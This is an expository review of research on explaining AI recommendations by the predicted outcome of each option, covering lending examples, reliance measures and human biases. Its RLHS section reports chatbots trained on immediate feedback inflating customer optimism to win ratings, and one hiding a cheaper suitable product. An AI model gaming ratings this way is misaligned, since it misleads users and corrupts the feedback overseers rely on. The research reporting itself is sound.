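# Explaining AI recommendations by the predicted outcome of each option, and what this does to human decisions

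## What it means to explain a recommendation by its predicted outcomes

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help people choose between courses of action. A bank officer may use one to decide on a loan, a doctor to choose a treatment, or an operator to pick a route for an uncrewed vehicle. Many of these systems recommend a single option and leave the final choice to the person. The models behind the recommendations are often too complex for users to follow, so researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, look for reasons that a system could show alongside its recommendation.

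A predicted-outcome explanation justifies a recommendation by showing the expected outcome of every available option, in a unit that matters to the decision, such as dollars of profit, days in hospital or minutes of travel. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) defined the idea in roughly these terms in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* and ran a pilot experiment on it in peer-to-peer lending. Organisations in medicine, finance, manufacturing and strategic planning had already used prescriptive models for decades. These models estimate the outcome of each option for a case and recommend the option with the best estimate. According to Jakubik and colleagues, however, nobody had yet studied how predicted outcomes, used as explanations, affect the decisions of the people who read them.

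### One loan, four displays

Suppose a lender is considering a loan of $10,000. If the borrower repays, the lender earns $1,800. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses $6,000, because part of the money has already come back in instalments. Refusing brings $0. With *p* as the chance of repayment, the expected result of lending, in dollars, is

1,800*p* − 6,000(1 − *p*) = 7,800*p* − 6,000.

This comes to +$630 at an 85% chance of repayment and −$150 at 75%. The break-even point is 6,000 ÷ 7,800, or about 77%, so a fairly small change in the estimated chance can change an expected profit into an expected loss.

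A system could show the lender any of four things about an applicant, separately or together.

| Display | Applicant with an 85% chance of repaying | Applicant with a 75% chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 15% chance of default | 25% chance of default |
| Recommendation | Lend | Refuse |
| Feature-based explanation | Credit score counted most, then income | Income counted most, then credit score |
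| Expected result of every option | Lend: +$630. Refuse: $0 | Lend: −$150. Refuse: $0 |

The risk score leaves out how much the lender stands to gain or lose. Three in four borrowers like the second applicant repay, but lending to them still loses money on average, which a lender can find out only by weighing the $1,800 gain from repayment against the $6,000 loss from default. The recommendation takes these amounts into account but doesn't show the size of the expected gain or loss. An applicant with a 78% chance of repaying and one with a 95% chance both get the recommendation "lend", although the expected gain is $84 for the first and $1,410 for the second. A lender with some private doubt about an applicant would want to know how large the expected gain is.

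A feature-based explanation shows which inputs, such as income or credit score, counted most in the model's output. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with AI help, distinguishes local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the model's decisions on a task overall. Either kind may help a lender notice that the model relies on an input that makes little sense, but neither gives the expected result of a loan in dollars. The survey also lists other information that experimenters have shown participants, including rules, similar past cases and confidence scores, but it has no separate entry for the expected result of each option.

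In the loan example, that last display is only the risk score in another unit, because the stakes are fixed and refusing always brings $0. The lender could calculate it from the risk score. The display adds more information when the stakes differ from case to case, as they do when loans have different sizes and interest rates, and more still when the choice itself changes the chances. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has a 25% risk of dying does not yet know whether an operation would lower that risk. The doctor needs two estimates, one with the operation and one without, and only one of them can be checked against what later happens to the patient. The other is an estimate of a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the option that nobody took and so can never be observed.

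The $630 figure is also an average, since each loan in the example either earns $1,800 or loses $6,000. A different loan, with a 99% chance of earning $700 and a 1% chance of losing $6,300, also has an expected result of +$630, but a cautious lender would hardly treat the two as the same.

### Why a consequence can serve as a reason

A forecast such as "lend: −$150" doesn't describe how the model works, and the case for calling it an explanation comes from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that, according to most writers on the subject, people who ask why something happened are asking why it happened rather than something else. These writers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. The questioner often leaves the foil unspoken, but listeners are good at guessing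 it.

Once there is a foil, its consequences can explain the choice. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A. If the trip would have taken longer on another road, we can say the vehicle took road A to save time, without examining how its route planner works. A predicted-outcome explanation has the same form. For example, the system recommends refusing an applicant rather than lending because lending would lose $150 on average. Jakubik and colleagues accordingly classify it as a "why not" explanation, although such explanations usually point to the inputs of the case, while this one points to what is likely to follow.

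*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system, which explains the choices of a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the paper's example, the program crosses a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it meets a wall and then up. The method turns the user's alternative into a second plan and simulates both plans with a model of how the grid responds. It then translates the simulated steps into events a person would recognise, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap, and reports the events that differ between the plans. This translation is needed because the program works with coordinates and reward values, which don't explain its choice to a user.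 The requirement that a predicted outcome be in a unit that matters to the decision addresses the same problem.

In a pilot survey of 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that respondents tended to prefer explanations of a whole plan to explanations of a single next move. This is evidence only about preference, since respondents looked at sample explanations and made no decisions themselves.

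Listing every option is convenient because the explainer doesn't have to guess which of them the questioner has in mind. Miller's survey notes that a why-question has no single inherent foil (the alternative used for comparison), so an explainer may address a contrast the questioner did not intend. A display that shows the predicted outcomes of lending and refusing lets a lender compare those two options, but it doesn't help a lender who was wondering about a $5,000 loan at a higher rate, because that option isn't listed.

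The larger limit is that the explanation doesn't show how the system reached its estimate. A lender who reads "−$150" knows why the system recommends refusing the loan, but not why it puts the chance of repayment at 75%. A feature-based explanation partly answers that question, and a system can show both. But if the true chance is 85%, refusing the loan gives up $630 on average. The display would still give a clear, relevant and well-formed reason to refuse, and it would look the same as if the estimate were correct.

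### Two terms that sound alike

Counterfactual explanations differ from explanations by predicted outcomes, although the two share vocabulary. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced them, also using a loan as an example. The bank refused the applicant because their income was £30,000, and would have offered the loan if it had been £45,000. The general form is that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another score if those inputs had been different and everything else the same. Ideally, the change in the inputs is as small as possible.

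A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been offered the loan if your income had been £45,000", describes how the model's output would change if the applicant's details were different. A predicted-outcome explanation keeps the applicant the same and compares what would happen under each decision. Wachter and colleagues write for the person affected by the decision, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time. An expected profit of −$150 is meant for the lender and would be little use to an applicant. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim about £45,000 by running the model again with that income, and Wachter and colleagues stress that the claim requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. "Lending will lose $150 on average" is a claim about the world, so it can be false even if it accurately reports the model's estimate.

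The other confusion comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which divides explanations into process-based and outcome-based ones. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, and an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision, including the reasoning behind it, in everyday language. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, repeat the distinction in a workbook built around a recruitment tool. "Outcome" here means the system's decision, so a plain account of which features of an application led to its refusal would be outcome-based even if it contained no forecast. These definitions may change, because the full document they belong to, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining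 decisions made with AI*, is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025.

### Following advice, and following it when it is right

The simplest measure of how a display affects decisions is reliance, the share of cases in which a person follows the recommendation. Over-reliance is measured by the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows. The discrimination gap is the share of right recommendations followed minus the share of wrong ones followed. It is zero for a person who follows every recommendation or follows them at random.

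Take 100 loan applications on which the system gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and four lenders who see all of them.

| | Right ones followed (of 80) | Wrong ones followed (of 20) | Reliance | Over-reliance | Discrimination gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 72 | 12 | 84% | 60% | 30 points | 80 |
| Lender B | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% | 15 points | 80 |
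| Lender C | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80 |
| Lender D | 72 | 4 | 76% | 20% | 70 points | 88 |

With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, so lender A's 80 correct decisions are the 72 good recommendations followed plus the 8 bad ones overridden. Lenders A, B and C are equally accurate but behave quite differently. If a new display made lender A behave like lender B, an experiment that recorded only accuracy would show no effect, even though the lender would now catch far fewer of the system's errors. The harm would appear later, when the system was often wrong over a run of cases.

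How often people follow advice is also a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. Jakubik and colleagues calculate that when advice is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows two-thirds of it, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third the person overrides. Newer experiments therefore tend to measure each kind of response to advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which recruited people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, counts four kinds: following correct advice, overriding incorrect advice, following incorrect advice and overriding correct advice.

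These counts depend on whether the right decision in lending is defined by what the applicant did or by the odds of repayment. If an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying defaults, the recommendation to lend was wrong by the first standard but sound by the second. Results that use different standards are not directly comparable.

A person may also appear to follow a recommendation when they had already reached the same decision on their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten compared only people's final decisions with the advice, as the table above does. Another ten had people decide alone first, then looked at whether they moved towards good advice or held out against bad advice. The second method isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires everyone to commit to an answer beforehand, which most people would not do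 when using such a system.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was incorrect. That 14-point gap is small. People also rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first judgement, so under-reliance is a problem as well as over-reliance.

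Trust is the confidence people report in a system, which may not match what they do. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, while another may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire in which lenders call the dollar figures helpful and reassuring doesn't show whether they would have lent to the right people.

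### Three views of the display

There are three main views on predicted-outcome explanations. The first is that people decide better when they can see the stakes and the margin, because they can weigh these against what they know themselves. The second is that the figures make people follow the machine too readily, especially when a figure is a loss, so they accept wrong recommendations they might have doubted if shown only "refuse". The third is that both effects matter less than whether the estimates are sound. If the −$150 estimate is wrong, a lender who understands it perfectly and acts on it sensibly will still turn away a good borrower.

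## The view that people decide better when they see expected consequences

Four independent arguments from statistics, medicine, military engineering and the training of language models support this view, but each assumes something about how people read the figures.

### The argument from information

A prescriptive model derives its recommendation from the predicted outcomes, but a lender who sees only the recommendation "lend" cannot work out the expected profit. Seeing the predicted outcomes therefore gives the lender all the information in the recommendation, as well as the expected profit.

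Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, ranked sources of information by what a decision-maker could achieve with each. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed the original restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. One source is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by rounding, blurring or dropping part of it. A recommendation is a garbling of the predicted outcomes. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that garbling can lower a person's expected utility (the average benefit, on whatever scale the person uses) or leave it the same, but never raise it. This is because anyone with the fuller source can reproduce the poorer one and act on that. A lender who finds the dollar figures useless can pick the larger one, which amounts to following the recommendation.

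Showing that people cannot do worse when they see predicted outcomes does not show that they do better. If a lender knows nothing beyond the model's data and cares only about expected profit, the predictions add nothing, because the recommended option is already the best one. They become useful when the lender has information that isn't in the model's data.

Suppose the model gives an applicant an 85% chance of repaying, and the lender has heard that the applicant's employer is in trouble. In the lender's experience, 34% of borrowers who default have an employer in trouble, compared with 18% of those who repay. Out of 1,000 applicants like this one, 850 will repay, and 153 of those have an employer in trouble. The other 150 will default, including 51 with an employer in trouble. So 153 of the 204 applicants with a troubled employer, or 75%, will repay. The expected result of lending drops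 from +$630 to −$150, so the lender should refuse.

The same news about an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying lowers the chance only to 91%. Lending still brings $1,095 on average, so the lender should still lend. The system recommends "lend" in both cases, and a lender who sees only that word can't tell the two applicants apart. If both kinds of applicant are equally common, this lender does best by lending to everyone with a troubled employer, which earns $447 per applicant. A lender who sees the figures refuses the weaker applicants and earns $525 per applicant in this group, which is $78 more.

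The calculation requires two things that a real lender may lack. First, the lender must be able to convert the $630 back to 85% by adding $6,000 and dividing by $7,800. This requires knowing both what they would gain if the loan is repaid and what they would lose if it isn't, so a display that also gives the chance of repayment would be more useful here. Second, the lender must know which facts the model's prediction already reflects. If the model's data include the employer's troubles, the 85% already accounts for them, and a lender who lowers it to 75% counts the same fact twice and turns away a good borrower.

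A feature-based explanation might reveal the double counting, but the dollar figures would not. Blackwell's ordering doesn't settle which display is better, because it is a partial order and leaves many pairs of sources unranked. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that it also doesn't measure how much more informative one source is than another. That paper applies the ordering to perfectly calibrated predictors, meaning, for example, that exactly 85% of applicants given an 85% chance of repaying do repay.

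Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use Blackwell's theorem to reach a less favorable conclusion about explanations. If an ideal user already sees all the inputs and the model's prediction, an explanation computed from them adds nothing, because it is a garbling of what the user already has. By the same reasoning, an ideal lender with the whole application could work out the chance of repayment unaided. Real lenders can't, so seeing the predicted outcome might help them. But the guarantee that more information does no harm also holds only for ideal users. The argument therefore applies only to a lender who can't make the forecast unaided but can use it perfectly.

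Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people used AI help to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over showing the prediction alone, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading. The experiment didn't test predicted outcomes, but its result is a reason not to assume that people behave like the theorem's ideal users.

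In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) models what happens when reading a prediction takes effort. In the model, a person can ignore the tool or use it, and using it takes more mental effort the more information it carries. A richer signal is better only if the improvement in decisions outweighs the extra effort. Gans writes about training predictors, but the trade-off also applies to displays. For a hurried lender, one word may be more useful than two dollar figures. Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues of radiologists who received AI probabilities and knew they were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. The information argument therefore rests on the assumption that people take a figure at its stated accuracy, revise it by the right amount when they know more, and can disregard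 it without effort.

### The argument from values

The consequences in the loan example are all measured in dollars. In medicine, consequences often have no common unit. Advocates of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together, hold that the patient should decide how much each consequence counts. The doctor knows more about what a treatment is likely to do, but can't infer from that how much the patient minds a week in hospital.

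Suppose an operation offers an 80% chance of being free of pain after a year but requires eight days in hospital, while tablets offer a 65% chance with no hospital stay. The operation adds 15 percentage points to the chance of being free of pain, or about 1.9 points for each day in hospital. It suits a patient who would give up less than that to avoid each day, and the tablets suit a patient who would give up more. A system that recommends the operation to both applies the same trade-off to everyone without showing it. Patients who see all four figures can decide for themselves how much pain relief they would give up to avoid the hospital stay.

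*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that doctors' weights also vary, because they penalise a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. For such cases it recommends Blackwell's comparison, which ranks information sources across all possible payoffs, so the fuller source is at least as good whatever the weights are. A recommendation is right for the weights used to produce it, but may not be right for others.

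Even lenders who care only about money can need different decisions from the same estimate. Under the rule Gans sets out, a lender should act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of the costs of both errors. This gives the lender in the example a break-even point of 77%. Another lender recovers more from defaulters and loses only $3,000 on each, so its break-even point is 62.5%. If an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying, the first lender should refuse and the second should lend, at an expected profit of $600. The 75% estimate is useful to both lenders, but a recommendation to refuse, computed for the first, would mislead the second.

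Gans argues that this is also a reason to keep preferences out of a model's training. Designers often train a model to treat one kind of error as worse than another. Under conditions that Gans specifies, this makes the model learn less about the world, so its estimates are closer to the average. Suppose a model trained without preferences can sort applicants into two equal groups, with a 65% and an 85% chance of repaying, while a model trained with preferences can only sort them into groups with a 74% and a 76% chance. A lender that needs a 77% chance to break even would refuse everyone if it used the second model. It would lose the $630 it could have made on each applicant in the 85% group, or $315 per applicant overall, and changing the threshold later couldn't recover the lost distinction. Some common ways of weighting errors violate Gans's conditions, so the result doesn't always apply.

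Some interfaces let people set the weights. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a robot route planner by Shaikh and Goodrich with three objectives, "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". In some versions, the user blends colours or moves sliders to balance the objectives, and the planner adjusts the route. In another, the user draws a route and sees how it compares with the best and worst possible routes on an objective. This version is the closest to a predicted-outcome explanation, because the user proposes an option and sees its consequences. Users found it the least appealing and the hardest to use, and preferred the colour palette. The study measured what people liked but didn't test whether their routes matched their priorities.

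The argument from values favours showing the consequences separately, because a single total such as +$630 already contains a judgement about risk that a cautious lender might not share. The argument also assumes that the display's wording doesn't affect how much weight people give each consequence, which research on framing gives reason to doubt. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people choose differently when the same facts are presented as a chance of loss or as a chance of success. They tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss, but to take a certain gain over a gamble. If a patient chooses the operation after reading "80% free of pain" but the tablets after reading "20% still in pain", part of the weighting has come from the wording instead of the patient's own values.

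### The argument from supervision

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, considered a different kind of user, an operator who supervises machines that make their own plans. One operator may oversee several uncrewed vehicles and must decide when to let a plan run and when to step in. The group's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sets out what the operator needs to know to make that decision. It adapts Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

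| Level | What the interface shows | Example from a planner for several vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Each vehicle's role and its route on a map |
| 2. Reasoning | Why the agent chose the plan, and the constraints it considered | Fuel and sensor limits that led it to send a more distant vehicle |
| 3. Projected outcomes | Predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these projections | Time to finish, probability of success, and wide margins around an uncertain path |

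Each level lets the operator check something different. An operator who sees only the route can check that it leads to the right place. The reasons let the operator spot a mistaken premise. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of an operator who has intelligence reports the agent lacks and realises from the agent's stated reasons that one of its constraints no longer matters. The projections let the operator compare the likely result with what the mission requires. According to Chen and colleagues, a predicted outcome that doesn't match the operator's intent should prompt a search for other plans.

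Predicted outcomes thus make up only part of the model. Chen and colleagues don't always require all three levels, however. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed actions and the projected outcome may inform the decision well enough. This is close to a recommendation with a predicted-outcome explanation, except that level 3 requires a projection only for the agent's own plan. In the same report, they also support showing the alternatives, saying that interfaces should let operators compare several solutions in a "what if" mode.

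Chen and colleagues want a transparent interface to help operators accept an agent's correct recommendations much more often than its incorrect ones, rather than to increase trust or reliance overall. They expect such an interface to lower trust in an unreliable agent. Experimenters have since tested the model with simulated vehicles.

Uncertainty belongs to level 3 because projections depend on many things that nobody knows exactly. Cha and colleagues describe this as a step beyond Endsley's original idea, and argue that operators who know how far to rely on a forecast can anticipate problems and keep their plans flexible. But people read probabilities badly, especially near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% changes the odds of success from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. A rise from 95% to 99% looks smaller, but it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%.

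Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people tried to tell hostile objects from friendly ones, with uncertainty shown by blurred icons, probabilities or both. People who saw only blurred icons did better than those who also saw the numbers. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest replacing single probabilities with ranges and graphics, and giving people special training for extreme values. They also advise that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. This may make operators' choices more consistent, but it is in some tension with the argument from values, because the designer's choice of wording influences how operators weigh the risks.

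Each added level of information gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with it, though the system can offset part of this by calculating the chance of success, which the operator would otherwise have to estimate. The argument from supervision therefore depends on operators having time to compare a projection with their own knowledge and treating it as a forecast that could be wrong. An operator who reads "90% chance of success" as clearance to proceed would gain little from the projection.

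### The argument from evaluation

People also judge advice to train the systems that give it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this goes wrong when an answer's value depends on what happens later. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The advice influences that guess, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making the customer too optimistic.

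Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a plausible consequence before they give feedback. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A separate simulation then shows, for instance, whether the product has the feature the customer needed, and the evaluator judges the service only after seeing this. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it contains errors, provided those errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot then gains nothing by giving an overly positive impression.

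They tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course advice. In each shopping scenario, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, so the training feedback didn't come from people. They scored true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

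In one set of shopping runs, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true benefit of −0.71. Training on feedback given with hindsight from simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes less accurately.

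Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants asked about products, received answers the models had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

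| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buyers' satisfaction ratings at the end of the conversation barely differed between the chatbots, so they were almost no help in telling which chatbot had served people better. Once buyers knew the outcome, the difference was large. This is good evidence that people judge advice better when they know its consequences, at least when the consequence is as clear as whether a television has the right resolution.

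It is weaker evidence for showing forecasts before a choice, because the participants decided first and learned the outcome afterwards. That outcome was a fact about the product, so they didn't have to interpret an expected profit or a 15% risk. The argument from evaluation assumes that people will give a simulated or predicted consequence similar weight to an actual one, and will use it to correct the impression left by fluent advice.

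Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. The evaluators had learned only how the chosen product turned out, so they could not penalise the chatbot for hiding a better one. Showing the outcome of every option would provide the missing comparison, but only if the forecasts are independent of the advice. Predicted-outcome explanations usually come from the same system that makes the recommendation. If its developers trained that system on how satisfied users felt after reading its forecasts, the training would reward exaggeration, as Liang and colleagues found with the shopping chatbot.

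## The view that predicted outcomes make people follow the machine too readily

Arguments for showing predicted outcomes assume that people will treat a figure as a forecast that may be wrong. Before running their lending pilot, Jakubik and colleagues suspected that many people wouldn't, and that someone who sees a negative figure beside an option may avoid it even when the system has misjudged the case. At least four mechanisms could produce this behaviour, and they call for different remedies. For example, more time to decide might make people anchor less on the figure, but it would do little about a dislike of losses.

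### Four ways a figure could mislead

Anchoring means giving a number seen first more weight in a judgement than its information deserves. In a well-known experiment from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% and people who saw 65 guessed 45%, as Jason Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*

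In lending, the displayed figure would pull the lender's own valuation towards it. Researchers often measure this pull by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a lender first values a loan at +$630, then sees the machine's prediction of −$150 and settles on +$240. The lender has moved $390 out of a possible $780, so the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. That weight may be reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) states that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when well-intentioned advice is independent of the person's own estimate, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Anchoring is the part of the movement that the prediction's accuracy can't justify. The cleanest test is to show lenders a figure that carries no information about the loan, such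 as the expected profit on another applicant's loan. If their valuations still rose and fell with that figure, anchoring would be the only one of the four mechanisms that could explain it.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Jakubik and colleagues hypothesised that people follow recommendations more often when the predicted outcomes are negative. A lender who believes a prediction of −$150 would refuse the loan with or without loss aversion, so loss aversion matters only when the lender's own estimate differs from the system's. If the lender values the loan at +$200, the system shows −$150, and the lender gives both figures equal weight, the average is +$25 and the lender lends. If the lender counts losses double, the average becomes −$50 and the lender refuses. When the lender's own estimate is −$150 and the system shows +$200, the lender who counts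 losses double also refuses, against the system's advice. Loss aversion should therefore make people follow "refuse" more often and "lend" less often, whereas anchoring would move their estimates towards the system's figure in either direction.

A change of wording would separate loss aversion from the other mechanisms. If the display counts the $200 that the lender could earn by leaving the money in a savings account, refusing shows +$200 and lending shows +$50. The difference is still $150, but neither figure is a loss, so any extra compliance due to loss aversion should disappear. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, found that framing and anchoring both affected how people worked with an AI helper. Some participants, particularly those who saw their choices framed as losses, trusted the helper too much and got worse results.

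*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a related kind of loss, in which a mistake feels worse to a person who made it against a recommendation. Suppose a default feels $2,000 worse to the lender when the system had advised refusing the loan. The break-even chance of repayment then rises from 77% to about 82%, so a lender who puts the chance at 80% refuses and gives up an expected $240. This would happen even if the display showed only the word "refuse". An experiment on loss aversion therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without figures.

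People might also take any explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Jakubik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people form a general impression of a system's ability and then stop checking individual recommendations. If so, lenders would follow a "refuse" recommendation more often when it came with any reason, and whether the display showed −$150 or −$1,500 would matter little. Reasons with random content can test this. In the hotel-review experiment where random highlights raised accuracy, people also followed the AI more often when they saw them.

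Other evidence suggests that people often don't read explanations closely enough for the content to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. But this was the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read closely. They spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed.

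Not every explanation probably makes people follow an AI too readily. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), written explanations that were hard to understand caused no more over-reliance than the prediction alone. If people took every explanation as a sign of competence, these should have had an effect too. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and follow it when checking takes too much effort. The type of explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people better at accepting correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but worse at sticking to their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

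Predicted outcomes are easy to read but hard to check. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) took logical fallacies in an explanation as a warning that the system was unreliable. A lender who sees only "−$150" gets no such warning, because the figure contains no reasoning to check.

The fourth mechanism is redundancy. When two independent appraisers agree, that is some evidence that they are right. But the recommendation "refuse" and the figure −$150 always agree, because the system derives the recommendation from the figure. If the model underestimates an applicant's chance of repaying, both will be wrong, and the figure will still seem to confirm the recommendation.

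Suppose a lender has private reasons to put an applicant's chance of repaying at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The lender knows from experience that the system recommends refusal twice as often for borrowers who default as for those who repay. The recommendation should therefore halve the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, which is still above the break-even point. If the lender then counts the predicted loss of $150 as a second, independent warning of equal strength, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, and the lender refuses. Read correctly, a loss that small is a mild warning, and it might have worried the lender less than the word "refuse" alone.

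Economists call this error correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count information when several signals share a source. On a scale from 0 (no double-counting) to 1 (complete double-counting), the median was 0.68 with correlated signals and 0.05 with uncorrelated ones, with 47 people in each group. According to the online appendix, the median was still 0.65 when the stakes were higher. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0.00, though people varied widely. A display with one recommendation and two figures is fairly simple, so many lenders may notice the overlap.

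To test for redundancy, an experimenter could tell half of the lenders that the system always recommends the option with the larger figure, so the recommendation adds no information to the figures. If lenders over-rely on the system because they count the two as separate evidence, telling them this should reduce the over-reliance. It should have no effect if the cause is anchoring on the figures or dislike of negative ones.

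The lender may also have already seen some of the information the model used, such as a credit score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a person who ignores this overlap can make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without it. The signal's net benefit is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from combining the two badly.

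### Experiments on anchoring

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people depart from an AI's wrong advice more often when they have more time. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, based on ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly study hours. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this accuracy.

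Participants then judged 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on screen and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases where the AI had been right, the researchers reversed its prediction, so the advice shown was right only 58.3% of the time. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The estimated rise was one percentage point per second, but this time effect is statistically uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

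In a second experiment, with 479 people, the researchers trained the AI on seven facts and showed participants three more that the AI lacked. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's predictions, with different rules for dividing the time. Overall accuracy barely differed: 61.9% for people alone, 60% for the AI, and between 61% and 61.9% for the groups with AI help.

The groups differed much more on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People working alone got 61.8% of these right. Three of the four groups that saw the AI's prediction got between 36.2% and 37.5% right. The fourth, which had extra time on low-confidence cases and saw a label saying whether the AI's confidence was low or high, got 43.8% right. The group with extra time but no label got only 37.5% right, so extra time alone helped little here. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the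 label's separate effect is unknown.

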